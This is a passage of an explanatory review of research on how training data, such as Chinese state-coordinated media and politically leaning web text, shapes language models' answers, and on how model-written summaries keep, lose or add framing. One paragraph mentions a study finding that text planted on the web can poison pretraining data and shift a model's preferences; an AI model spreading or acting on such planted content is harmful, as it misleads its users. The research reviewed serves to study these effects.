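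Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who removed official websites from the training data would leave most of the matching text in place. Most of the matching documents shared passages with a state-coordinated article but did not reproduce all of it.

Waight and colleagues report that these documents outnumber pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That ratio compares text found anywhere on the web with the pages of one site. When they made the comparison fairer by searching for copies of Wikipedia's text in a similar way, the ratio was still 12 to 1.

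Companies don't publish the training data of commercial models, so the researchers tested what five OpenAI and Anthropic models had memorised. They took 1,000 twenty-word phrases distinctive of state-coordinated media, gave the models the first ten words of each, and counted the near-exact completions. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. This is good evidence that the phrases were in the training data, but a memorised phrase may not affect a model's answers to other questions.

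### Adding scripted news to a model

To test for an effect on answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta whose training data had included very little Chinese. They trained different versions on up to 64,000 documents from one of three sets: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or Chinese web pages that didn't match the state-coordinated articles. They then gave every version the same post-training in English. They used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers to questions about China with those of a model that had the same post-training but none of the additional pretraining.

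After extra pretraining on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer to nearly 80 percent of the questions in Chinese. That figure counts small and large differences equally, but the answers to "Is China an autocracy?" show how large a difference could be. Without extra pretraining, the model answered that China is "an autocratic country". After 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China "is a democratic country", while the version trained on the same number of ordinary web pages still answered that it was autocratic.

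This experiment is the paper's strongest causal evidence because the researchers changed the training text and kept the post-training the same. But all three sets of documents made the answers more favourable, so part of the effect comes from Chinese-language text in general. The web pages weren't a fully neutral comparison, since censorship affects what people in China publish online.

The size of the effect is weak evidence of how large it would be in commercial models. Llama 2 was trained on the scripted articles at the end of its pretraining, when new text tends to have more influence, and its training data included little other Chinese text to balance them. The researchers acknowledge the effect of this timing and describe the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism. They also repeated it with Llama 3.1.

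### The same question in two languages

Nobody outside the companies can retrain a commercial model this way, so Waight and colleagues asked the models the same questions in Chinese and English. They expected the Chinese answers to depend more on Chinese training text. In the Llama experiment, the effect had been strongest in Chinese and spread most to languages with a similar script, such as Japanese.

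Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, both translated into the same language. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time for other questions, which is no different from chance. With LLM judges and a similar set of questions, the figures for China were 68.8 percent for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6 for GPT-3.5, 84.0 for GPT-4o and 88.2 for Claude 3 Opus. These estimates barely changed when the researchers checked them with DSL, the method that combines machine labels with a smaller set of human ones.

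The researchers then replaced their own questions with ones that real people had asked about Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party. They took 822 from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its national language. The researchers asked four models roughly 134 questions about each country, in that language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language favoured its leaders and institutions. For the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly less favourable. To check whether generally warmer phrasing in some languages explained the pattern, the researchers also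 asked about the United States and China in the same languages, and the pattern did not appear.

These audits are paired tests in which only the language of the prompt differs, but other differences between languages could also affect the answers. Some languages have much less training text, and companies may do less post-training in them. People may also write more warmly about their own country even without state influence. Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations and base their conclusion on all six together. They also say that their two collections capture only part of the state's influence, and that they can't observe a commercial model that never saw state-controlled text. The studies make it likely that such text contributes to the gap between languages, but how much of the gap it explains is unknown.

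This influence can be unintentional. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the same researchers write that they have no evidence of governments trying to influence models in the past. A smaller study in their *Nature* paper, on countries' vaccine schedules, suggests that other institutions can have a similar effect through the text they publish. People can also influence models deliberately by planting text on the web. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that such text could reach training data and shift a model's preferences, which gives anyone with a message to spread an incentive to try.

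### Newer models

The models in the *Nature* paper were out of date by publication, so the researchers repeated several studies and posted the results on a companion website. *Model Audit* covers nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The *Cross-National Audit* found that the earlier relationship with press freedom also appeared in newer models.

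The original study's percentages aren't directly comparable with the website's. The study counted refusals, which usually lost to a full answer in the other language, while the website leaves out questions that a model refused to answer. That removes more than a fifth of the questions in *Model Audit* for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Comparing a model's Chinese and English answers can make a slant towards China look small if it appears in both languages. Chinese answers from DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, were more favourable to China than its English ones only 59 percent of the time, because the English answers were already strongly favourable. The *Cross-Model Audit*, which compares different models in the same language, ranked DeepSeek as the most favourable to China in both languages.

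Newer models also completed more of the memorised phrases, according to *Memorization Evidence*. Some of that increase may come from changes in the test. The newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to four times as much, and the new scoring method accepts a match anywhere in the completion.

### Left and right in open training data

The most direct evidence on political lean in English comes from Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues' *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026). They studied three open models with public pretraining data: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Two language models labelled samples of 145,000 to 474,000 documents from each dataset as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 95 percent of the pretraining documents were neutral, and most of those had nothing to do with politics.

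| Dataset | Used for | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio | Correlation with model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 | 0.96 |
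| DPO mix | OLMo 3, preferences | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 | 0.93 |

For the correlations in the last column, Ceron and colleagues scored datasets and models on eight policy issues, such as a larger welfare state and tighter limits on migration. They used GPT-5.4 mini to record whether each document supported or opposed each policy. A dataset's score is (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing), so it runs from −1 to 1. To score the models, the researchers asked them to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, collecting 2,160 answers to each statement across different wordings. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.88.

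A smaller share of the post-training data than of the pretraining data was political, but that political content leaned further left. On five of the eight issues, the example answers took a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining data. But OLMo 3 already leaned in the same direction on each issue before post-training, and the correlation rose only from 0.91 to 0.96.

### What the correlations can support

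Each correlation is based on only eight points, one for each policy issue. The true value could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.46 and 0.98 for Falcon 2, and between −0.09 and 0.93 for Pythia. Pythia's range includes zero, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to the model's many invalid answers.

A bigger problem is that the stances in the four pretraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so Falcon 2's answers would probably match OLMo 3's training data about as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues chose datasets with little overlap to rule out shared documents as the explanation, but different documents can still express similar opinions. A stronger test would compare models whose training data contain different stances.

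Using a model to label the data could also raise the correlation, because the labelling model may share the leanings of the models under test. If GPT-5.4 mini tends to label unclear documents as supporting the policies it favours, the data's scores will move towards those of a typical model. GPT-5.4 mini and another model both matched human labels on 200 documents fairly well, with an F1 of 0.81, but their errors could still be mostly in one direction.

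The left-to-right ratios have a related weakness. On a test set of American news articles, the labelling models' precision and recall imply that they wrongly called about 8 percent of other articles left-leaning and about 5 percent right-leaning. Both rates are higher than the total shares the models flagged in any training dataset. The models must make fewer such mistakes on ordinary web pages, most of which aren't political, but the second test set couldn't measure how many because it had only left- and right-leaning documents. The narrow range published for Dolma 3's ratio, 1.73 to 1.82, covers only sampling error.

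The direction of the imbalance is more certain. For three of the four pretraining datasets, Ceron and colleagues also counted articles from news outlets with known leanings, a method that needs no classifier, and found more from the left. In the news test, the labelling models also missed left-leaning articles more often than right-leaning ones, which would make the measured left-to-right ratios too low. Ceron and colleagues say their study can't show that changing the data would change the models' stances by a corresponding amount.

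### Pretraining or post-training

If learned tendencies come from pretraining, a developer would have to change a corpus too large for anyone to read. Post-training data are much smaller and easier to change. The evidence on which stage matters more is mixed, partly because researchers have tested different tendencies.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the effects of pretraining, post-training on instructions and random variation between training runs. They concluded that cognitive biases in models come mainly from pretraining and that the other two have minor effects. One of the biases was the framing effect from Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem, which concerns how a model responds to wording rather than whether its own wording favours one side.

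Pretraining can also affect post-training. Developers often guide post-training with a reward model, which is a language model trained to predict which outputs people prefer. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on different pretrained models favored different values even when the preference data and training process were identical. Changing the source and amount of preference data didn't easily remove the difference.

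The main contrary evidence comes from *It's the humans, not the data* (2026), which compares seven open models from the United States, France and China before and after post-training, using multiple-choice questions in English, French and Chinese. It attributes geopolitical bias to post-training and reports that the language of the prompt can amplify that bias. This may also explain the gap between Chinese and English in the audits by Waight and colleagues. But models often answer test questions poorly before post-training, as Ceron and colleagues note, so a tendency that is already there may be hard to detect. The Llama experiment also shows that pretraining text can create a tendency of this kind, because only that text differed between the versions.

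The mathematics of post-training suggests how both stages could matter. In a common method, a model earns a reward for outputs that people prefer and pays a penalty for moving too far from its pretrained probabilities. Without the penalty, as Resnik explains, the model could lose the abilities it gained in pretraining. For the choice between two words, the best balance is

new odds = old odds × exp((reward for "reform" − reward for "cut") / β)

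where β is the strength of the penalty. If the raters don't care which word appears, the rewards are equal and the odds stay at 7 to 3. If the reward for "reform" is higher by an amount equal to β, its probability rises from 70 to 86 percent. An equally large preference for "cut" lowers it to 46 percent and reverses the likeliest word.

So post-training may change a model's answers on the subjects that developers and raters pay attention to, while leaving its other wording habits mostly unchanged. For example, many companies have reason to think about how a model describes China's political system, but far fewer will have considered which verb it should use for a council vote on rent subsidies.

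### Does bias follow from how models are built?

Resnik makes a stronger claim, that harmful bias is an unavoidable result of how current language models are designed. He gives three statements that are true of nurses in the United States today: they work in healthcare, are likely to wear blue at work, and are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of the meaning of "nurse", while the other two merely happen to be true. Using the second is harmless, but it would be wrong to assume from the third that a woman in a dress at a party is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. All three appear in text as patterns of words that occur together, and nothing in the prediction loss trains a model to treat them differently.

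Resnik doubts that post-training can separate them later, because it replaces the biases of a huge number of writers with those of a few raters, whose norms may soon be out of date. A training penalty also keeps the model close to what it learned before. He cites Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models could describe African Americans positively when asked about them directly and still show prejudice against people who wrote in their dialect.

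Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, doubts the premise that models cannot tell what a word means from what merely tends to be true. Resnik concedes that he hasn't proved the premise, but he wants critics to offer more than a model's own answers, since a model can describe a distinction correctly and fail to apply it elsewhere. Other people think his conclusion is obvious because no human or machine has a neutral viewpoint. He has some sympathy with them, but argues that people can choose to change a model's design, unlike human nature. He had surprising difficulty finding systematic studies of actual harm outside the laboratory, but argues that potential harm is reason enough for caution.

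The weakest step is from the loss to the model. Training can teach a model a distinction that isn't explicit in the loss if the distinction helps predict text, and people write a great deal about stereotypes and loaded words. A model trained on enough political commentary can probably predict that critics of a benefit cut will object to the word "reform". But it may not use that knowledge when it writes. In Liu's experiment, models used to remove framing from news articles undid only a small part of it.

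A weaker version of Resnik's argument is enough for framing. The prediction loss doesn't reward a model for treating two sides evenly, so any evenness has to come from the corpus, the post-training or the prompt. Resnik says his own, stronger conclusion could change for models that learn from carefully selected text.

### Answers to questions, not summaries or labels

Waight and colleagues studied Chinese state media by asking models open questions about governments, and Ceron and colleagues studied left–right content by asking models to agree or disagree with policy statements. Neither team tested whether models' summaries or labels of articles reflect the same training text. They also measured valence and political stance, which are coarser than framing. Apart from work linking partisan pretraining to hate-speech detection, the claim that training text affects summaries and classifications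 is mostly an inference.

The effect could well be weaker in summaries than in answers to open questions, because the source supplies facts and wording. It could still persist where the source gives little guidance, as with the article that only slightly favoured the tenants. Labels may be more affected than summaries, since a model has to choose a single term and can't mention the alternative.

Waight and colleagues sorted a sample of Chinese-language political requests to ChatGPT and found that 18 percent asked for help with existing writing, including proofreading, translation and summarising. Another 30 percent asked for information or opinions, and half asked for new text such as school essays. Researchers could test summaries directly by giving each version of Llama 2 from the group's pretraining experiment the same article about a party congress, asking for a three-sentence summary,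 and comparing which details each summary keeps and how it describes them.

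## What summaries do with the framing of their source

A 100-word summary of a 700-word article leaves out most of the article, including some of its framing. How much of the framing remains depends on which parts of the article the model draws on, whether it copies or replaces the loaded words, and whether it makes clear who used them.

Reporters usually put their angle first, as the Ledger did, so a summary that closely follows the opening tends to keep that angle. When a model summarises several articles at once, their order also affects the summary. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) compared summaries of about 220 words with their full source articles. The summaries were consistently most similar to the first article in the prompt, for all three stances tested. A user who pastes in the Ledger article before the Courier article may therefore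 get a summary more like the Ledger's, although similarity in meaning is only a rough guide to framing.

### How a judgment loses its owner

Suppose the Courier also quotes Ana Ruiz, the head of a tenants' union, who called the vote "a cruel decision". A summary could treat her remark in several ways.

| Summary | What has gone |
|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz of the tenants' union called the vote "a cruel decision". | Nothing important |
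| A tenants' union criticised the vote. | The force of the judgment |
| Critics called the vote cruel. | The speaker's identity |
| The cruel vote saves the city $4.8 million a year. | Any sign that somebody said it |

In the last version, "cruel" has become part of the description instead of the main point. A reader who wants to dispute the sentence will probably check the $4.8 million and overlook the judgment. The model took the word from the article, so a check for made-up content may miss the problem.

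*Attributable by Construction* (2026), which proposes building summaries from claims tied to their sources, gives an example from coverage of a drug recall. In one article, the company recalling the drug said an impurity had come from an outside solvent supplier. In another, US Food and Drug Administration investigators traced it to the company's own plant in Ohio. An ordinary model-written summary described the impurity as "linked to a third-party solvent supplier" and left out the investigators' finding. It cited the first article, where a reader could have found the passage, but did not attribute the claim to the company.

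A citation can show where a statement came from without showing whose judgment it is. *Where did you get that?* (2025) studied links between summary sentences and source sentences. Annotators counted a link as support if the source sentence backed at least some of the information. By that standard, "the cruel vote" could pass with a link to Ruiz's quote. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) comes closer to the problem with a checklist that has LLM judges check whether a summary treats jokes, hypotheticals and quotations from others as such, instead of as the speaker's own position. Such checks are hard to word well. One round of changes to the checklist lowered the pass rate for consistent summaries from 78.4 to 54.9 percent.

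Assistants can also change the words inside quotation marks. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 broadcasters assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The assistants were not given articles to summarise, but they often condensed articles they had found. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes, the journalists found that 12 percent had significant errors in those quotes. Perplexity, for example, quoted a union leader in Birmingham as complaining of "drastic pay reductions", when she had said "savage pay cuts". The BBC's own evaluations suggest that assistants were getting better at a related task, distinguishing fact from opinion. The share of answers with problems doing so fell from 12 percent in December 2024 to 3 percent in mid-2025.

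### Steering a summary towards its source's lean

Early research on whether summaries keep their source's stance measured political lean, because classifiers for it already existed. In *P3SUM*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) argued that a summary should be faithful to the writer's perspective as well as to the facts. They used a classifier to label news articles and their summaries as left, centre or right. For six summarising systems, including ChatGPT, more than half of the summaries received a different label from their source article.

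The reference summaries in two standard datasets changed label just as often, in 57 and 61 percent of cases, which makes that figure less alarming. One of the datasets, XSum, pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. In 38 percent of these pairs, the classifier labeled the article left-leaning and the summary right-leaning. It is hard to believe that so many summaries reversed the politics of their articles. The classifier probably handles very short texts badly, and some of the label changes in the models' summaries must be errors of the same kind.

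Liu and colleagues then built a system, P3SUM, to keep the lean in place. It uses a diffusion model, which starts with random noise in place of the whole summary and refines all of it over 1,000 steps. At each step, the classifier estimates the lean of the current draft, and the system adjusts the scores of the possible words:

new scores = old scores + λ × (gradient of the classifier's score for the article's lean)

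The gradient gives the direction in which to change the word scores so that the classifier assigns a higher probability to the article's lean, and λ sets the size of the step. On CNN/DM, a dataset of CNN and Daily Mail articles, this adjustment raised the share of P3SUM summaries that kept the article's label from 40 to 55 percent, compared with 49 percent for the best other system. On the other two datasets, P3SUM was ahead by less than two percentage points.

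Even these modest gains overstate P3SUM's performance, because the classifier that steered its summaries also scored them. Simply telling the other models to preserve the stance gave mixed results. It raised Llama 2's score on XSum from 43 to 52 percent but slightly lowered Falcon's on a dataset of political news.

### Keeping the moral words

Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025), in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, returned to prompts with newer models and a finer measure. They studied moral framing, which presents an action as right or wrong, and assumed that journalists choose or quote morally loaded words on purpose. Their 400 articles came from a dataset in which human annotators had marked the events in each sentence and labelled 21 percent of them as morally loaded, or about 24 per article. Three models (Llama-3-70B, Command R+ and DeepSeek R1) summarised 60 of the articles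 in up to 200 words, using five methods:

- The plain prompt only asked for a summary.
- The direct prompt also asked the model to preserve the article's moral framing.
- In the self-listing method, the model first listed the loaded words and then tried to keep them.
- In the classifier method, a smaller model trained on the human annotations supplied the list.
- In the human-list method, the annotators' own list went into the prompt. This would be impractical in ordinary use but shows what a good list could achieve.

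Two automatic measures tracked the words. The moral count is the number of different loaded words from the article that reappear in the summary. The moral divergence compares the mix of ten moral categories, such as fairness and loyalty, in the two texts. It would catch a summary that kept many words about harm but dropped every word about fairness. If P is the mix in the article, Q the mix in the summary and M their average, it equals

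½ × KL(P‖M) + ½ × KL(Q‖M)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Resnik also used in his definition of bias. A value of 0 means the two mixes are identical.

The methods ranked in the same order on both measures for all three models. Llama's summaries scored best for general quality, so human raters evaluated those. Two crowd workers per article highlighted the morally framed passages and rated how well each summary preserved them. Eight experts in media and communication rated the summaries of 24 articles as wholes. Both groups used a scale from 1 to 5.

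| Method | Moral count | Moral divergence | Crowd rating | Expert rating | Quotes per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.85 | 0.26 | 3.15 | 2.83 | 1.15 |
| Direct | 6.49 | 0.24 | 3.22 | 3.46 | 1.32 |
| Self-listing | 7.31 | 0.23 | 3.20 | 3.67 | 3.98 |
| Classifier | 8.75 | 0.21 | 3.40 | 3.96 | 3.37 |
| Human list | 10.02 | 0.17 | 3.33 | 3.71 | 3.30 |

Summaries written from a plain request lost most of the source's loaded words, even though 200 words is generous for a summary. The list-based methods kept more of them with no clear loss of general quality. Crowd ratings improved significantly only with the classifier and the human list, by about a quarter of a point. The experts rated the plain summaries clearly lowest, but 24 articles were too few to distinguish between the other four methods.

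The moral count did not correlate significantly with the crowd's ratings, and the human list kept the most words but did not get the highest rating from either group. Liscio and colleagues suspect that including too many loaded words leaves less room for the article's main points. The count also scores "the cruel vote" and "Ruiz called the vote cruel" the same, so it can't show whether a summary attributes a word to the person who used it.

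The quotes better show whose framing it is. The articles had 4.27 quotes on average, 2.33 of them with a morally loaded word. Plain summaries had 1.15, 0.38 of them with a loaded word. The summaries therefore had about 16 percent as many loaded quotes as the articles, and 40 percent as many other quotes. Some of this gap may come from models trimming quotes to a few words, but the most pointed quotes seem the most likely to be dropped. The list-based methods kept three to four quotes per summary, so a prompt that asks only for certain words can also bring back some of the speakers.

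Asking models to preserve moral framing also led to more complaints that they had added it. When explaining why they preferred one summary to another, the experts sometimes objected to moral wording in passages that had been neutral in the article. These objections made up 23 percent of the comments on self-listing summaries, 17 percent with the human list and 14 percent with the direct prompt, but only 3 percent with the plain prompt and 2 percent with the classifier. The percentages imply only about 11 such comments for self-listing and one for the plain prompt. Still, it makes sense that a model told to preserve moral framing would sometimes add it, a fault that the FIFO benchmark tests for directly. A poor list isn't the whole explanation, because the experts also raised this objection with the human list.

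### Nine models and one judge

Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, tested a newer and larger group of models for political lean. Five were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and four were smaller open models: Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, Phi 4 mini and Qwen 3. The articles came from a collection with AllSides labels, in equal numbers from the left, centre and right.

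The models first labelled 12,000 articles. Claude did best, with 48 percent correct, where guessing would get 33 percent. The commercial models chose "centre" too often. Each model then wrote summaries of about 100 tokens for another 1,000 articles under four instructions: faithful, centrist, left and right. Gemini 3 Pro labelled all the summaries. The table shows how often Gemini's label matched the article's AllSides label, for the faithful summaries, or the instruction, for the others.

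| Model | Faithful | Left | Centrist | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% | 85% | 97% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41% | 52% | 95% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44% | 64% | 95% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 89% | 94% | 61% |
| Grok 4 | 44% | 95% | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 41% | 12% | 89% | 7% |

Across all nine models, faithful summaries matched the article's label only 38 to 44 percent of the time. Most of the errors were "centre" labels, and models instructed to write a left or right summary rarely produced one on the opposite side. Kennedy and colleagues call this "center-collapse" and treat it as a failure in both the models' labels and their summaries.

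But Gemini was also a weak judge of the full articles. Its F1, averaged over the three labels, was 0.433, and its kappa was 0.205. Because the three labels were equally common, chance agreement is one third, and the kappa formula can be turned round to give its accuracy:

accuracy = 1/3 + 0.205 × 2/3 = 0.47

Even if a summary had kept all of the article's lean, Gemini would probably have matched the AllSides label only about 47 percent of the time. The summaries fell 3 to 9 percentage points short of that. Gemini did about 14 points better than guessing on full articles and 5 to 11 points better on faithful summaries. By this rough estimate, the summaries kept between a third and four fifths of the lean that Gemini could detect. The two sets of articles were different, and each summary score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the best models may have lost almost none of it.

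The collapse towards the centre is equally ambiguous, because Gemini also chose "centre" too often for full articles. A centre label on a summary may therefore mean either that the summary lost its source's slant or that Gemini overuses the label. The high scores for centrist summaries are weak evidence for the same reason. Gemini could recognise a strong slant, and labelled 95 percent of Grok's deliberately left-slanted summaries and 83 percent of its right-slanted ones as intended. The slant in ordinary news is probably much fainter than in summaries written to order. Kennedy and colleagues also give this explanation for the low scores for faithful summaries.

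The experiment doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that safety training strongly shapes these results, because it didn't compare versions of a model with different safety training. Grok may have followed the steering instructions more literally. To measure how much political lean the summaries lost, the researchers could have had Gemini label the same 1,000 articles in full and compared each label with the one for its summary. The P3SUM results suggest that people would still need to check the labels, since a model may judge long and short texts differently.

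### Clinical and social-care notes

Summaries of case notes can affect what care a person receives. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used a London council's real notes on 617 older people. Rickman made a male and a female version of each note, identical apart from the gendered words, and had four models summarise both at six length settings. The two recent models were small versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024.

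Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences between men and women in themes or word choice, but Gemma's did. Gemma's summaries used about 5 percent more words about physical health for men, and "unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 times for women. In one pair, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Invented diagnoses were very rare, so the gap came mainly from what Gemma left out about women. Words from a list of subjective terms, such as "dirty" and "rude", appeared almost equally often for both. Llama 3's result calls for some caution because Rickman had also used the model to correct and gender-swap the notes, so it was summarising text it had produced itself.

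Gemma also attributed information to its source more often in summaries about women than in those about men. It used the word "text" 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men, largely because women's summaries more often opened with phrases like "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", while men's more often stated the needs directly. Attributing the needs to "the text" gives the reader nothing to check and takes up space that could be used to describe them.

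In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026), Zhou, Guo and colleagues studied tools that draft notes from recorded conversations between clinicians and patients. They searched 66,297 sections of drafts from clinics in California, and the versions that clinicians signed off, for 251 potentially stigmatising terms. At least one term appeared in 21.4 percent of the drafts and 24.0 percent of the final versions, so human editing made the notes slightly worse by this measure.

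The list is crude, however. "Control" accounts for about a third of the hits in the drafts, and doctors often use it for blood pressure or blood sugar. Zhou and colleagues also didn't compare the drafts with the conversations, so the study doesn't show which terms the tools carried over and which they added.

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents a scoring system for summaries of medical records. Physicians recorded whether stigmatising language appeared in the original notes and in the models' summaries, which gave the most direct opportunity to measure carry-over. However, the paper reports only how often all the physicians agreed, which was 61 percent of the time for the notes and 87 percent for the summaries. It doesn't report the share of stigmatising notes that led to stigmatising summaries, which is needed to measure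 carry-over.

### Preserve, neutralise or attribute

Researchers disagree about what a summary should do with framing, partly because they have different readers in mind. Liu and colleagues want summaries to preserve it. Someone who asks for a summary of an editorial wants to know what the writer thinks. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences* similarly concludes that medical note-taking systems must preserve the patient's voice. Emotions, uncertainty, social circumstances and patients' own explanations of their illness could disappear, according to Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies*. But a model that preserves a patient's voice may also preserve a clinician's prejudice, and Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that their method could reinforce stereotypes in the news.

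Medical records are also where neutral summaries make the most sense. One clinician's irritation can stay in a patient's record for years, and the next clinician rarely needs it. It may also influence models. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) used invented clinical cases with controlled changes in wording, and found that stigmatising language skewed models' decisions. The medical scoring system therefore requires summaries to be free of such language. Deciding what to remove is difficult. Even with training material on stigmatising language, the system's physicians agreed fully on only 61 percent of the notes. "Refused" can sound like blame, but a doctor needs to know that a patient turned down treatment.

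Attribution keeps the judgment and lets the reader discount it. It is the only one of the three aims that deals well with conflicting sources, as in the drug recall, where the reader needs to know which account came from the company. But the wording of an attribution can also frame a claim. *Artificial Intolerance* cites a note that a patient "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" as an example of stigmatising language. The note names the speaker and quotes him, but its wording still suggests that he is exaggerating. Zhou and colleagues' list includes "states", "believes" and "apparently" because such words can cast doubt on a patient. Clinicians added these three words about 2,500 times, over a third of all the terms they introduced.

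When someone in the source makes a judgment, attributing it with a plain verb such as "said" is still the best default, because it takes only a few words and loses the least information. Records are an exception when the judgment has no bearing on care, because attributing an old insult still repeats it. Attribution is also harder when the framing has no speaker, as with the Ledger's angle, because the model first has to detect it. Liscio and colleagues suggest giving readers two summaries, one that keeps the framing and one that neutralises it. Comparing them would make the angle easier to see but would double the reading.

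## Framing that summaries add

A summary can also contain framing that its source lacked. One word may be enough, such as "lifeline", which appeared in the earlier summary of the Eastmere vote but in neither newspaper. A model can also add a cause. Neither newspaper explained why the councillors voted as they did, so a summary that opens "Facing a budget shortfall, Eastmere's council" gives them a respectable motive that the source didn't. "Under pressure from landlords" would give them a worse one. Both phrases sound like background, so a reader who hasn't seen the article has little reason to question them.

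A model's summary may also change who the story is about. In *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025) had five models write headlines for news reports about Donald Trump's false claim, made in a 2024 debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. One original headline was "Springfield Haitians, other residents respond to being at center of immigration debate". A model replaced it with "Trump's Unsubstantiated Claims About Haitian Immigrants Spark Controversy in Springfield". The model's headline leaves out the residents' response and mentions Haitian residents only as the topic of Trump's claims.

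In a test by Raman and colleagues, all five models named the immigrants' ethnicity more often than the original headlines did. A score for political lean would barely reflect this change. By the researchers' own measure, the models significantly strengthened a headline's partisan lean in 3.0 percent of cases and reversed it in 0.2 percent. The articles were about Haitian immigrants, so the models made the ethnicity more prominent but didn't introduce it. The test covered only 14 outlets' reports on a single claim.

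A model summarizing several articles can add framing without using loaded words, by taking more facts from one article than from another. If it takes four facts from the Ledger and one from the Courier, every sentence in the summary has a source, but the balance comes from the model rather than from either newspaper.

### Counting framed summaries

The FIFO benchmark is a large attempt to count how often summaries contain framing. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) collected 15,499 summaries by 27 systems, and they published a revised analysis in 2026. The summaries are all of BBC articles from XSum, a dataset of one-sentence summaries, and a system limited to one sentence has to choose an angle.

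Pastorino and Moosavi count a summary as framed if it presents the article through an identifiable interpretation. A summary can do this by using evaluative wording, naming a cause, assigning blame, or stressing some things and omitting others. Three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) labelled each summary "framed" or "not framed" by majority vote. An expert in framing analysis also labelled 320 of the summaries, consulting a second expert on doubtful cases. The models' majority labels agreed with the expert labels at a kappa of 0.616, just above the usual threshold for reasonable reliability.

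One article was about a study of mislabelled meat in South Africa. The human summary reported that, according to the study, shops had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat as burgers and sausages. A system's summary described "a growing scandal" over "meat products that contain animals". It added the judgment that this was a scandal, and it left out the study and which animals were sold, the detail that made the story news.

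Large models such as GPT-4 and Claude often had higher framing rates than the human summaries, whose rates were about 53 percent for political news and 31 percent for health and science. Nearly all the most capable models exceeded the political figure, and many exceeded the other. Smaller, older systems often had lower rates than the human summaries, but Pastorino and Moosavi attribute much of that to poor writing. A garbled sentence may be too unclear to present its subject in a particular way.

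### How the calibration changes the rates

These percentages are not the shares that the jury flagged. The expert agreed with 77.8 percent of the jury's "framed" labels, and judged 16.3 percent of the summaries that the jury called "not framed" to be framed after all. Pastorino and Moosavi therefore count each flagged summary as 0.778 of a framed summary and each unflagged one as 0.163. If the jury flags a share q of a system's summaries, the calibrated rate is

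0.778 × q + 0.163 × (1 − q) = 0.163 + 0.615 × q

| Share flagged by the jury | Calibrated rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16% |
| 24% | 31% (human summaries, health and science) |
| 40% | 41% |
| 60% | 53% (human summaries, politics) |
| 80% | 66% |
| 100% | 78% |

Every system's rate must fall between 16 and 78 percent, however the system writes. A 40-point gap between systems in the jury's labels becomes a 25-point gap in their rates. The order of the systems stays the same, because a higher jury share always gives a higher rate.

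This calibration gives a sensible average for the whole collection, but it is less suitable for comparing systems because it treats every flag as 77.8 percent likely to be correct, whichever system wrote the summary. In practice, false alarms make up a larger share of flags when a system rarely adds framing, and very few of them when nearly all its summaries are framed. The calibration therefore pulls every system's estimate towards the average.

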